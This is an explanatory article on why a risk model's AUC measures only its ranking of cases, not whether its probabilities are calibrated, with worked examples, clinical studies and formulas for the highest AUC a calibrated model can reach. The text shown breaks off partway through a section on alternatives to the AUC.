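# Why AUC cannot show whether a risk model is well fitted, and what happens with more than two classes

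## What do AUC and calibration each measure?

A risk model estimates the probability of an event for each person or case, such as a heart attack within ten years, a malignant tumour, or a new arrest after release from jail. The AUC, one of the most widely used figures for judging such models, measures only how well a model ranks cases by risk. A model can therefore have an excellent AUC and still give probabilities that are badly wrong.

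### Scores, cut-offs and the ROC curve

A risk model gives each case a score, which users usually read as a probability. The event is the yes-or-no outcome being predicted, and the base rate is the share of cases in which it occurs.

ADNEX estimates, before surgery, how likely an ovarian tumour is to be malignant. It is a convenient example because *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) reports 32 performance measures for it on a single group of patients. Of the 894 women in the group, 434 had a malignant tumour, a base rate of 49%.

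Using a score to make a decision requires a cut-off, the score at which the decision changes. The commonly recommended cut-off for ADNEX is 10%, and patients who score at or above it are candidates for more extensive surgery. Two rates describe how a cut-off performs. The true positive rate, or sensitivity, is the share of cases with the event that score at or above the cut-off. The false positive rate is the share of cases without the event that do so. At 10%, ADNEX flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumours, a true positive rate of 95%, and 164 of the 460 with benign ones, a false positive rate of 36%.

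The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every possible cut-off. Raising the cut-off lowers each rate or leaves it unchanged. A cut-off of zero flags everyone and one above the highest score flags no one, so the curve runs between the bottom left and top right corners of a square. The AUC is the area under this curve. It is 0.5 when the scores are unrelated to the event, and 1 when every case with the event scores higher than every case without it. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91.

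### AUC as a count of pairs

An area is not an easy thing to interpret. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, gave radiologists a plainer reading, building on earlier work in signal detection: the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the disease ranks above a randomly chosen patient without it. To compute it, pair every case that has the event with every case that does not. A pair in the right order earns 1 point, a tie earns ½, and a pair in the wrong order earns nothing. The AUC is the average:

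$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{n_1 n_0}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left[\mathbf{1}(s_i > s_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}(s_i = s_j)\right]$$

Here $i$ runs over the $n_1$ cases with the event and $j$ over the $n_0$ cases without it, $s$ is a case's score, and $\mathbf{1}(\cdot)$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise.

Five invented patients are enough to do this by hand.

| Patient | Score | Event? |
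|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | yes |
| B | 0.6 | no |
| C | 0.6 | yes |
| D | 0.3 | no |
| E | 0.1 | no |

Two patients have the event and three do not, which makes six pairs. A outranks B, D and E, for 3 points. C ties with B, for ½, and outranks D and E, for 2 more. The AUC is therefore 5½ out of 6, or 0.917. The area under the ROC curve is the same. As the cut-off drops through 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the point (false positive rate, true positive rate) moves from (0, ½) to (⅓, 1), then (⅔, 1), then (1, 1), and straight lines joining these points form the curve.

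The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so halving all five would leave it unchanged at 0.917.

In Hanley and McNeil's example, one reader rated CT images from 109 patients with neurological problems on a five-step scale from definitely normal to definitely abnormal. The 51 abnormal and 58 normal images form 2,958 pairs, and the ratings scored 2,642 points, for an AUC of 0.893. These ratings are not probabilities, so nobody could check whether a 4 was too high or too low, only whether abnormal images tended to get higher ratings than normal ones. The AUC suits such ratings well, but it is much less informative about a model that gives a patient a risk of 12%.

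### Why AUC became popular

The AUC is appealing partly because it needs no cut-off, since the ROC curve covers all of them. In machine learning the usual alternative was accuracy, the share of cases that a model classifies correctly, which does depend on a choice of cut-off. Accuracy also depends heavily on the base rate. If 1% of people have a disease, a rule that declares everyone healthy is 99% accurate, but its AUC is 0.5 because every pair is a tie. Bradley (1997), in *The Use of the Area Under the ROC Curve*, compared six learning algorithms on six medical data sets and recommended the AUC over accuracy for anyone who wants a single number.

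Ideally, an evaluator would choose a model by weighing the harm from its missed cases against the harm from its false alarms, but as Bradley noted, people rarely know how large those harms are. The AUC also lets evaluators compare models without this information.

AUC does not depend on the base rate because the true positive rate is calculated only among people with the condition, and the false positive rate only among people without it. Doubling the number of healthy people in a study, with the same spread of scores, changes neither rate. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) traces the preference for measures that use only the order of scores to fields where they made sense. Psychologists fixed the proportions of each class when they designed an experiment. Designers of search systems had a fixed number of results to show on a page, however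 good or bad the results were. Machine learning researchers then adopted the same measures to compare algorithms, at a stage when no one was about to act on an individual score.

Gneiting and Walz (2021), in *Receiver operating characteristic (ROC) movies, universal ROC (UROC) curves*, counted well over 15,000 scientific papers on ROC analysis published in 2019 alone. They say the AUC measures *potential* predictive ability, and they refer readers to quite different methods for assessing a model's actual value in use. Evaluators do not always use those methods. In the systematic review *In-hospital mortality risk prediction models for patients with acute coronary syndrome*, every study reported the AUC or its equivalent, the C-index, but five gave no information about whether the predicted probabilities were right.

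### Calibration

Statisticians call the ability to separate cases with the event from cases without it discrimination, and that is what the AUC measures. Calibration is agreement between the stated probabilities and what happens. A model is calibrated, or well fitted, if, for every score $s$ that it gives,

$$P(\text{event} \mid \text{score} = s) = s$$

In a calibrated model, 20% of the cases that score 20% have the event. *What is Validation?*, a guide to criminal justice risk tools from the US Bureau of Justice Assistance, explains that if a tool predicts a 40% risk of reoffending for people leaving a correctional facility, about 40 in every 100 people with that prediction should reoffend.

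Calibration is a property of groups of cases. A single person either has the event or does not, so a score of 0.7 for that person is off by either 0.3 or 0.7. But if ten cases score 0.7 and seven of them have the event, the model is perfectly calibrated on those ten.

Neither good discrimination nor good calibration guarantees the other. Flores and colleagues give the extreme case of a calibrated model that does not discriminate, which weather forecasters call the climatological forecast. It gives every case the base rate as its score, so if 10% of patients have the disease, every patient gets a score of 10%. The model is calibrated because 10% of the group does have the disease, but it is useless for deciding whom to treat.

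Because calibration is a claim about every score at once, people check it with several tools, some cruder than others. The crudest is the ratio of observed to expected events. The expected number is simply the sum of the scores, so with $y_i$ equal to 1 if case $i$ has the event and 0 if not,

$$\text{O:E} = \frac{\sum_i y_i}{\sum_i s_i}$$

A ratio above 1 means the scores are too low on average, and a ratio below 1 means they are too high. The five patients above had two events against an expected 2.5, a ratio of 0.8. ADNEX had a ratio of 1.23, meaning there were 23% more malignant tumours than its scores predicted, even though its AUC on the same women was 0.91.

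The ratio catches scores that are too high or too low overall, but not scores that are too extreme, with the high ones too high and the low ones too low. For those there is the calibration slope. The evaluator converts each score to log-odds, $\text{logit}(s) = \ln\frac{s}{1-s}$, and fits the line

$$\text{logit}\,P(\text{event}) = a + b\,\text{logit}(s)$$

The slope is $b$, and its ideal value is 1. If $a$ is 0 and $b$ is ½, the scores are too extreme. Cases that score 90% have the event only 75% of the time, and cases that score 10% have it 25% of the time. A slope above 1 means the scores are too close to the base rate. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, and Van Calster and colleagues judged the spread of its scores about right, but the scores were too low overall. When the researchers held $b$ at 1 and fitted only $a$, which is then called the calibration intercept, they got 0.81, where a calibrated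 model would give 0. Taken at face value, a shift of that size means that a woman with a score of 10%, the recommended cut-off, had a risk of about 20%.

Both of these figures are averages, so a model can do well on them and still be wrong somewhere in the middle of the range of scores. The reliability diagram, or calibration plot, shows the whole range. It sorts cases into groups by score, often ten, and plots each group's average score on the horizontal axis against the share of the group that had the event on the vertical axis. A calibrated model gives points along the diagonal. Points below the diagonal mean the model overstates the risk, and points above it mean the model understates the risk, as ADNEX did across nearly the whole range. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, recommends plotting each group at its average score rather than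 its midpoint, since cases may bunch at one end of the group.

The expected calibration error, or ECE, boils the diagram down to one number. Take the gap between average score and observed frequency in each group, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with larger groups counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\,\left|\bar{y}_k - \bar{s}_k\right|$$

where group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $n$ cases, an observed frequency $\bar{y}_k$ and an average score $\bar{s}_k$. If 300 cases average a score of 10% and 15% of them have the event, while another 100 average 60% and 40% of them do, the ECE is ¾ × 0.05 + ¼ × 0.20, or 0.0875. The result depends on how the evaluator draws the groups. Opposite errors inside one group can also cancel, as *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out. Put 50 cases that score 10% together with 50 that score 30%, and suppose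 the true frequencies are the other way round. The group's average score is 20%, its observed frequency is 20%, and its contribution to the ECE is zero.

The Brier score avoids grouping altogether. It is the mean squared gap between each score and what happened:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (s_i - y_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better, and a model scores 0 only if it predicts 1 for every case with the event and 0 for every case without it. The predictions for the five patients have a Brier score of 0.126. Halving those predictions raises it to about 0.18 but leaves the AUC unchanged. Poor discrimination also raises the Brier score, so it doesn't measure calibration alone. It also depends on the base rate. Predicting the base rate for everyone gives a Brier score of 0.25 when half of all cases have the event and about 0.01 when one in a hundred does, so a very low Brier score for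 a rare event may not show that a model predicts well.

### When the order is enough

Some uses of a risk model require only a ranking of patients. A triage nurse, for example, needs to know who should be seen next. If ten beds are free, they go to the ten patients with the highest scores, and the same ten would get them even if every score were twice what it should be. AUC is a sensible measure for this use because it depends only on the ranking.

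A rule such as "treat everyone above 20%" is different because it compares each score with a fixed level of risk, above which treatment is worth its side effects and cost. Flores and colleagues observe that the rule works even if some scores are wrong, as long as cases above the cut-off really do have a risk over 20% and cases below it a risk under 20%. AUC cannot show whether the scores meet even this condition. A patient who is told their score and makes plans based on it needs it to be right wherever on the scale it falls.

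Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, describe a comparison of QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, two models that predict the ten-year risk of cardiovascular disease. Researchers tested both on two million patients in the United Kingdom. Their AUCs were almost the same, 0.771 for QRISK2 and 0.776 for NICE Framingham, but QRISK2 was well calibrated and NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the actual treatment threshold of 20% risk, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

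## How can a model rank perfectly and still give wrong probabilities?

QRISK2 and NICE Framingham had almost the same AUC but would have led to very different numbers of men being selected for treatment. In the extreme, a model can rank every pair of cases correctly, and so have an AUC of 1, even though every probability it gives is wrong.

### Two models with an AUC of 1

In a hypothetical group of ten people, four go on to have the event. Model P gives each of those four a score of 0.40 and each of the other six a score of 0.20. Pairing each person who has the event with each person who doesn't makes 4 × 6 = 24 pairs. The person with the event has the higher score in every pair, so the AUC is 1.

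As probabilities, the scores are poor. Everyone with a stated risk of 40% had the event, and no one with a stated risk of 20% did. With each distinct score as its own group,

$$\text{ECE} = \tfrac{4}{10}\,|1 - 0.40| + \tfrac{6}{10}\,|0 - 0.20| = 0.36$$

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{4 \times 0.60^2 + 6 \times 0.20^2}{10} = 0.168$$

Model Q gives the four people 0.51 and the other six 0.50, which is nearly even odds for everyone. All 24 pairs are still in the right order, so the AUC is again 1. The ECE is 0.496 and the Brier score is 0.246. But if an evaluator used a group running from 0.5 to 0.6, all ten people would fall into it, with an average score of 0.504 and an observed frequency of 0.40, and the ECE would be only 0.104.

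### Why the AUC stays the same

Multiplying P's scores by 0.05 and adding 0.49 gives Q's scores. This change is rank-preserving, meaning that the higher of any two scores is still the higher one afterward. Let $g$ be any rank-preserving change, $i$ any case with the event, and $j$ any case without it.

- If $s_i > s_j$, then $g(s_i) > g(s_j)$. The pair earned 1 point before and earns 1 point now.
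- If $s_i = s_j$, then $g(s_i) = g(s_j)$, because $g$ turns equal scores into equal scores. The pair earned ½ and still earns ½.
- If $s_i < s_j$, then $g(s_i) < g(s_j)$. The pair earned nothing and still earns nothing.

No other case is possible, so every pair keeps its points. The AUC is the sum of those points divided by the number of pairs, which is also unchanged. The AUC therefore stays the same, however $g$ changes the size of the scores.

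*Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability* (Song, Li and Liu, 2026) gives this proof. *proxymate* (Darmon, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), which describes software that Meta uses to check stand-in measurements, warns that a change that never reverses the order of two scores may still make them equal. For example, changing P's 0.20 to 0.40 while leaving 0.40 alone turns all 24 pairs into ties, and the AUC drops from 1 to 0.5. *proxymate* also notes that no rank-preserving adjustment can raise a low AUC, so a model that ranks badly needs replacing.

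The whole ROC curve stays the same too. For any cut-off $c$, a case's old score is at or above $c$ exactly when its new score is at or above $g(c)$, so the two cut-offs flag the same cases and give the same true and false positive rates. Every cut-off on the new scores also flags a group that some cut-off on the old scores would have flagged. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a paper on threat scores in cybersecurity, adds that accuracy is the same at matching cut-offs.

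A rank-preserving change can turn P's two scores into any two probabilities, as long as the first stays higher, such as 0.02 and 0.01, 0.99 and 0.98, or 1 and 0. The AUC is 1 for all of them. Gneiting and Walz count this invariance as a strength and list it among the properties that any extension of ROC analysis should keep. It is a strength for ratings such as the radiologists', but not for probabilities.

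Changing the scores without changing their ranking can raise, lower or preserve the Brier score. Moving from P to Q raises it from 0.168 to 0.246, replacing P's scores with 1 and 0 lowers it to zero, and replacing them with 0.64 and 0.44 leaves it at 0.168. Song and colleagues also found that the Brier score and AUC disagreed on real data. They tested monitors that estimate, while a language model is still working on a problem, whether its final answer will be right. On problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, one monitor had a Brier score 0.182 better than a moving-average baseline, but its AUC was 0.107 below that of the best standard baseline.

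### Perfect order and no order at all

Model R gives all ten people the base rate, 0.40. It makes no attempt to tell them apart.

| Model | Score of the four with the event | Score of the six without | AUC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.40 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.168 |
| Q | 0.51 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.496 | 0.246 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.24 |

Q ranks perfectly and R does not rank at all, yet R has a slightly better Brier score. Someone choosing between them by AUC would prefer Q by the largest margin a useful ranking can have over a useless one. P has a better Brier score than R despite its much larger ECE, because its two predicted probabilities, though both wrong, still separate higher-risk from lower-risk cases.

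R is perfectly calibrated because it is a climatological forecast, which gives everyone the overall frequency of the outcome. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, point out that anyone can also produce a calibrated model by dividing people into any set of groups and giving each person the frequency observed in their group.

Only a badly calibrated model can have the faults of P and Q. A calibrated model could not give these people the scores that P does, because some of those with a score of 0.40 would have to be free of the event.

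### What happens at a fixed cut-off

Suppose a clinic treats everyone with a score of 0.5 or more. This threshold is a common default, and Cruz and colleagues note that it gives the fewest errors when the scores are the true probabilities. If the clinic uses model P, it treats nobody and misses all four people who need treatment, while if it uses model Q, it treats everybody, including the six who do not need treatment.

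Each model has a range of perfect cut-offs, above 0.20 and up to 0.40 for P, and above 0.50 and up to 0.51 for Q. The AUC of 1 guarantees that a perfect cut-off exists but does not show where it is. To find one, the clinic needs people whose outcomes it already knows, and for Q the cut-off must also fall within a range only 0.01 wide. If the clinic's rule were "more than 0.5" instead of "0.5 or more", Q would make no mistakes, but only by luck.

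With scores of 0.64 and 0.44, a cut-off of 0.5 also classifies every case correctly, although the Brier score is the same as P's and the ECE, at 0.408, is worse. Even a measure that responds to the probabilities may fail to predict how a model will perform at a particular cut-off.

Cruz and colleagues found a fault similar to Q's in practice. They asked 17 language models questions about people in US Census data, such as whether a person earned more than $50,000, and used the probability a model assigned to each answer as its risk score. The scores ranked people well but were widely miscalibrated. Scores from models without instruction training overstated how uncertain the outcomes were, while those from instruction-trained models tended to understate it.

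### Four models with an AUC of 0.75

The ten people are an extreme case. Assel, Sjoberg and Vickers (2017), in *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests*, give a more ordinary example. They start with hypothetical patients, a base rate of 20%, and a well-calibrated model with an AUC of 0.75, then make three miscalibrated versions of the model by adding a constant to the log-odds of every score. Adding 1 makes the model overestimate risk, subtracting 1 makes it underestimate risk, and subtracting 2 makes it underestimate risk severely. Adding a constant doesn't change the ranking, so all four models have the same AUC.

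To compare the models as guides to treatment, they used net benefit, which counts patients rightly treated and subtracts a penalty for patients treated unnecessarily. For a cut-off $t$ and $n$ patients,

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{\text{true positives}}{n} - \frac{\text{false positives}}{n}\times\frac{t}{1-t}$$

The cut-off sets the penalty for unnecessary treatment. A doctor who treats at a 5% risk accepts up to 19 unnecessary treatments to avoid one missed case, so each unnecessary treatment subtracts 1/19 of a point. The table shows net benefit per 1,000 patients, so a value of 120 is as good as finding and treating 120 true cases with no unnecessary treatment.

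| Strategy | Score given to a patient whose true risk is 20% | Brier score | Net benefit, 5% cut-off | Net benefit, 10% cut-off | Net benefit, 20% cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-calibrated model | 20% | 0.139 | 159.5 | 123.6 | 71.6 |
| Overestimating model | 40% | 0.171 | 158.3 | 116.0 | 42.3 |
| Underestimating model | 8% | 0.154 | 148.3 | 98.6 | 41.3 |
| Severely underestimating model | 3% | 0.176 | 92.1 | 37.2 | 7.6 |
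| Treat everyone | – | – | 157.9 | 111.1 | 0 |

The well-calibrated model does best at every cut-off. At 5% and 10%, a doctor would do better to treat everyone than to use either of the models that underestimate risk. The AUC does not show these differences.

The mechanism is the same as with P and Q. A 10% cut-off on the underestimating model selects only patients whose true risk is at least 23%, and on the severely underestimating model only those at 45% or more. At that cut-off, doctors using the well-calibrated model would treat about 71% of patients, and those using the severely underestimating model about 7%. A doctor who knew the size of the error could lower the cut-off on the severely underestimating model from 10% to about 1.5%, treat exactly the same patients as with the well-calibrated model, and recover the full net benefit of 123.6.

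Two of the bad copies, the overestimating and the severely underestimating model, also have worse Brier scores than a model that gives every patient a 20% risk, which would score 0.16. This repeats the comparison of Q and R at a realistic AUC. The Brier score isn't a safe guide to treatment either, which was the main argument of Assel and colleagues. The underestimating model has a better Brier score than the overestimating one, but the overestimating model is the better choice when missing a case is much worse than treating someone unnecessarily.

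Real models make errors of this kind. ADNEX had an AUC of 0.91, but its scores were too low by 0.81 on the log-odds scale, nearly as much as those of the underestimating model here. Ren, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction*, found many more such errors when they had four language models predict yes-or-no outcomes in 31 data sets, from fields such as medicine and finance, without any training examples. GPT-4o mini had a median AUC of 0.72 and a median ECE of 0.24. The calibration curves often lay entirely above or below the diagonal, so the scores on a given data set were consistently too low or too high. Ren and colleagues conclude that the models often identified which facts about a person mattered but misestimated how common the outcome was.

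### What critics of the AUC conclude

Ecologists face the same problem when they map where a species is likely to live. Lobo, Jiménez-Valverde and Real (2008), in *AUC*, give five reasons not to use the measure for such maps, the first being that it ignores the predicted probabilities and how well the model fits. They note that a model which overestimates or underestimates every probability can still discriminate well, and that a model with correct probabilities can discriminate poorly. In their example, a species has a 40% chance of being present in one half of a territory and a 60% chance in the other. A model that predicts exactly those probabilities has an AUC of only 0.6. The AUC is low because the species lives almost anywhere, and no model that distinguishes only the two halves could raise it.

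Lobo and colleagues grant that ignoring the size of scores helps when comparing tests that use different units. They say the most important reason to drop the measure altogether is that adding distant places where the species obviously cannot live raises the AUC without improving the model. Their case therefore doesn't depend only on the AUC's failure to measure fit, and it is strongest for maps.

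Flores and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for medicine, writing that the AUC "entirely disregards calibration". They say it measures how a model would perform if someone had first corrected its probabilities. In their example of predicting hospital deaths among intensive care patients, the AUC was noticeably better for African American patients than for Caucasian patients. However, the probabilities were badly miscalibrated for the African American patients and almost perfectly calibrated for the Caucasian patients. The researchers acknowledge that the public data contain too few African American patients to settle whether this holds more widely.

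The critics disagree with other specialists about the remedy. Van Calster and colleagues still recommend the AUC, but only as a measure of discrimination, with a separate check of calibration. Flores and colleagues object that the two results come in different units, so no one can tell whether better ranking makes up for worse probabilities. They propose a single score that puts both kinds of error in the same units by averaging net benefit over a plausible range of base rates. Where the base rate and the cut-off are known, plain net benefit also puts both errors in the same units, as it did for the four models with an AUC of 0.75.

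## Can a well-calibrated model reach an AUC of 1?

Models P and Q ranked all ten people correctly but gave them the wrong probabilities. A calibrated model can also have an AUC of 1, but only if every score it gives is 0 or 1. If it correctly gives some people a risk of 12% or 60%, its AUC must be below 1.

### Why the scores must be 0 or 1

If a model has an AUC of 1, every pair gets a full point, so no one with the event has the same score as anyone without it. For any score the model gives, either everyone with that score has the event or no one does, so the observed frequency is 1 or 0. In a calibrated model the score equals the observed frequency, so every score is also 1 or 0.

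Conversely, a model that predicts a risk of 1 for everyone who will have the event and 0 for everyone else is calibrated and has an AUC of 1.

*Risk prediction for individual patients and the pitfalls of selecting an optimal prediction model* (Van Dalen, 2026) gives the example of 100 patients who each have a 25% risk of cardiovascular disease. About 25 will get it and 75 will not. Since all 100 have the same score, the roughly 1,875 pairs of one patient who gets the disease and one who does not are all tied. For the AUC to be 1, either all 100 patients or none of them would have to get the disease, and then the 25% prediction would be wrong.

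The proof applies to a whole population. In a small sample, a calibrated model can get an AUC of 1 by luck. If a sample has two patients, with true risks of 70% and 30%, there is a 49% chance that only the first has the event, which gives an AUC of 1. UCSF's textbook chapter *Risk Predictions* states that a prediction can perform perfectly only by chance. It contrasts this with diagnosis, where the patient already has the disease or does not, so a good enough test could have an AUC of 1. A prediction is made before the random event that settles the outcome, so its highest possible AUC is almost always lower.

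### How high the AUC can go

How far below 1 the AUC falls depends on how the scores vary across the population. Pick two people at random, with scores $r$ and $s$. In a calibrated model, the first has the event with probability $r$ and the second is free of it with probability $1-s$, so the chance of both is $r(1-s)$. The average score of a calibrated model is the base rate $b$, so the average of $r(1-s)$ over all pairs is $b(1-b)$. The AUC is the part of this total that comes from pairs where $r$ is above $s$, plus half the part that comes from ties:

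$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{b(1-b)}\left[\iint_{r>s} r(1-s)\,dF(r)\,dF(s) + \tfrac{1}{2}\iint_{r=s} r(1-s)\,dF(r)\,dF(s)\right]$$

Here $F$ is the distribution of scores in the population. For example, if risks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the base rate is ½, ties have no weight, and

$$\int_0^1\!\int_0^r r(1-s)\,ds\,dr = \int_0^1\left(r^2 - \tfrac{r^3}{2}\right)dr = \tfrac{1}{3}-\tfrac{1}{8} = \tfrac{5}{24}$$

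Dividing by $b(1-b) = ¼$ gives an AUC of 5/6, or about 0.83.

Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama (2026), in *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC*, prove an equivalent formula for the true probabilities. They also prove that no other way of scoring people from the same information can have a higher AUC. Their version uses the larger of $r(1-s)$ and $s(1-r)$. The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, which leads to a simpler form:

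$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{D}{4b(1-b)}$$

where $D$ is the average gap between the scores of two randomly chosen people. Evenly spread risks have a $D$ of ⅓, which gives 5/6 again. For the species in Lobo and colleagues' example, with its chances of 40% and 60%, $D$ is 0.1, which gives the AUC of 0.6.

A perfectly calibrated model usually cannot reach an AUC of 1. *Use and Misuse of the Receiver Operating Characteristic Curve in Risk Prediction* (Cook, 2007) traces this result to Diamond's 1992 paper *What Price Perfection?*, which gave a maximum AUC of 0.83 for evenly spread risks. Gail and Pfeiffer showed in 2005 that the maximum changes with the distribution of risk, and Cook then calculated it for populations like those in studies of heart disease.

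The table combines some of Cook's ceilings with figures from van Dalen and from *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models* (2021), by the cardiologist Ralph Stern. Every row is for a perfectly calibrated model.

| Risks in the population | Base rate | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread from 0% to 100% | 50% | 0.83 |
| Evenly spread from 0% to 50% | 25% | 0.72 |
| Evenly spread from 0% to 2% | 1% | 0.668 |
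| Evenly spread from 49% to 51% | 50% | 0.507 |
| Two clusters, near 0% and near 100% | 50% | 0.93 |
| Bunched closely around 10% | 10% | 0.63 |
| Average 10%, with 1 person in 100 above 40% | 10% | 0.76 |
| Average 2.5%, with 1 person in 100 above 23% | 2.5% | 0.89 |

Risks of 0–2% and risks of 49–51% have the same average gap, two-thirds of a percentage point, but the AUC is much higher for the first range. When the average risk is 1%, a person at 2% has twice the average risk, while a person at 51% is barely above an average of 50%. In the formula, a low base rate makes $4b(1-b)$ small, so the same $D$ raises the AUC more. This explains why Cook's population with an average risk of 2.5% has a higher ceiling than the one with an average of 10%. Cook puts the ceiling for ten-year cardiovascular risk in the general population at roughly 0.75 to 0.90.

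Halving a model's scores leaves the AUC unchanged, as the proof about rank-preserving changes showed. But halving people's actual risks changes who has the event, and for evenly spread risks it lowers the AUC from 0.83 to 0.72.

### Why "0.7 is good" has no fixed meaning

Van Dalen notes that researchers usually call an AUC under 0.6 poor and one over 0.8 good, and describe values in between as anything from poor to good. An AUC of 0.76 would be the highest a calibrated model could reach in the population with an average risk of 10%, but well below the highest possible in the population with an average risk of 2.5%.

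The highest possible AUC can be well below 1 even in a simple problem. *Extending ROC Analysis to Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction with an Interval-Based AUC (iAUC)* (2026) includes a simulation with a single measurement. Its values follow one bell curve among cases with the event and another among cases without it, with the two curves one standard deviation apart. A model that gave the exact probability of the event for every value of the measurement would have an AUC of only about 0.76.

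The highest AUC a well-calibrated model can reach also depends on the group of people being assessed. *change in patient population can affect auc*, a teaching demonstration with simulated data, begins with diabetic patients, among whom a blood sugar measure predicts foot ulcers with an AUC of 0.77. Adding 1,000 people without diabetes, none of whom develop ulcers, raises the AUC to 0.93, although the measure is no better at distinguishing which diabetic patients will develop ulcers. Van Dalen expects a similar effect with a model that predicts death within ten years partly from age. It may look excellent among people aged 19 to 80 and poor among those aged 70 to 80.

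Van Dalen found 44 abstracts of papers that validated two cardiovascular risk models, SCORE2 and QRISK3. Of these, 96% reported the AUC, but only 22% gave numbers for calibration, and 26% did not report calibration at all.

Some of van Dalen's conclusions go too far, however. In one simulation, 100,000 people had normally distributed risks, and the true risks had an AUC of 0.67. Van Dalen concludes that a calibrated model of a normally distributed risk can never exceed this. But the figure depends on the standard deviation, which was about 15 percentage points in the simulation. With a standard deviation of 10 points around the same average of 50%, the formula gives 0.61, and a distribution wider than the simulated one would give more than 0.67.

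Van Dalen also writes that tools with an AUC above the ceiling are "increasingly inaccurate". Ushio and colleagues prove only that a tool can't beat the ceiling with the same information, except by luck in a sample. A tool that uses more information can beat it and still be calibrated, because it can tell apart people who previously had the same score. If a new blood test divided the 100 patients at 25% into 50 at 10% and 50 at 40%, the old and new scores could both be calibrated, and the AUC would go up.

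The highest AUC a well-calibrated model can reach depends on the population and on the facts known about each person. It might be 1 with complete knowledge, if ten-year outcomes are settled in advance. Van Dalen thinks this is very unlikely for heart disease or dementia, which have many causes and an element of chance, but that it may be true of some inherited conditions.

Nobody knows the true risks in a real population, so the ceiling must be estimated. Ushio and colleagues do this for data where something close to the true probabilities is available, such as images that many people have labelled. Putting a model's own scores into the formula works only if they are calibrated. In their simulations, scores that were too extreme or too close to 50% gave clearly wrong estimates until the researchers corrected the scores using known outcomes.

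### Why a new risk factor barely moves the AUC

The ceiling matters most when researchers decide whether to add a new blood test or other risk factor to a model. Cook considers a marker that triples a person's risk. A high level raises a 1% risk to 3%, which makes little difference to treatment. It raises an 8% risk to 24%, enough to change the treatment that the US cholesterol guidelines of the time recommended. Yet such a marker may hardly change the AUC.

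Cook found this in data from the Women's Health Study, which followed 26,901 initially healthy women for about ten years. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model with age, blood pressure, smoking and total cholesterol raised the AUC only from 0.77 to 0.78. But about 34% of the women whose estimated risk had been between 5% and 20% moved to a different risk category, and most moves were improvements. Among the women whose risk was 5–10% in the model without HDL, the 593 who moved down had an observed risk of 3.7%, and the 291 who moved up to 10–20% had an observed risk of 14.7%. Adding a random variable instead of HDL moved fewer than 1% of the women in each category.

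Cook argues that if researchers had included only variables that clearly raised the AUC, they would have left out cholesterol and most of the other factors in standard heart disease models.

Stern (2022), in *Why Risk Factors Minimally Change the ROC Curve AUC*, started with an approximate distribution of ten-year heart attack and stroke risk among US adults, as estimated by the pooled cohort equations, the model American doctors use. The average risk was about 7%. Stern then added an imaginary factor that a quarter of people have, that doubles risk, and that is unrelated to everything already in the model.

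Everyone's score changes. A person at 5% moves to 4% without the factor or to 8% with it. But they are replaced at 5% by people who were at 6.25% and lack the factor, and people who were at 3.125% and have it, so the number of people near 5% stays almost the same. The AUC of a calibrated model depends only on the distribution of scores, not on which person has which score, so it rises only from 0.788 to 0.800. In the simpler formula, the average gap between two people's risks grows from about 7.6 to 7.9 percentage points. But 9.1% of the population crosses the 7.5% threshold that Stern uses for starting a statin, 3.7% upwards and 5.4% downwards.

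Cook concludes that the AUC is too insensitive for choosing risk factors, and that researchers should look at how many people a new factor moves to a more accurate risk category. Stern replies that the AUC is the better guide to clinical benefit, because treating people according to risk helps only to the extent that the model spreads out their predicted risks, and because people who cross a category boundary in opposite directions largely cancel out.

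Net benefit can help settle this. In a calibrated model, each person with a score $r$ above the cut-off $t$ adds $(r-t)/(1-t)$ to the total on average, so net benefit also depends only on the distribution of scores. With Stern's distribution and a cut-off of 7.5%, net benefit is 28.8 per 1,000 people without the new factor and 30.1 with it. The factor moves 91 people in every 1,000 across the cut-off, but the gain is equivalent to finding 1.3 more true cases per 1,000 without treating anyone else unnecessarily. This mostly supports Stern. Counting the people who change category greatly overstates the benefit, even when the new categories are more accurate. The AUC cannot show whether the gain is worth having, which depends on what the test costs. Cook is still right that a patient whose risk turns out to be 24% instead of 8% has learned something important.

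### Comparing models on the same people

The AUC can still help in choosing between models. When two calibrated models score the same people, the base rate is the same for both, so the model with the higher AUC has the larger average gap between people's predicted risks and tells people apart better. Stern's earlier paper therefore defends the AUC as a measure of how widely a model spreads risk. This defence depends on both models being calibrated, and NICE Framingham, for example, was not.

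If spread is what matters, researchers could also report it directly. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) proposes using the mean and standard deviation of the risks, and shows that the Brier score of any calibrated model is

$$\text{Brier} = b(1-b) - \text{SD}^2$$

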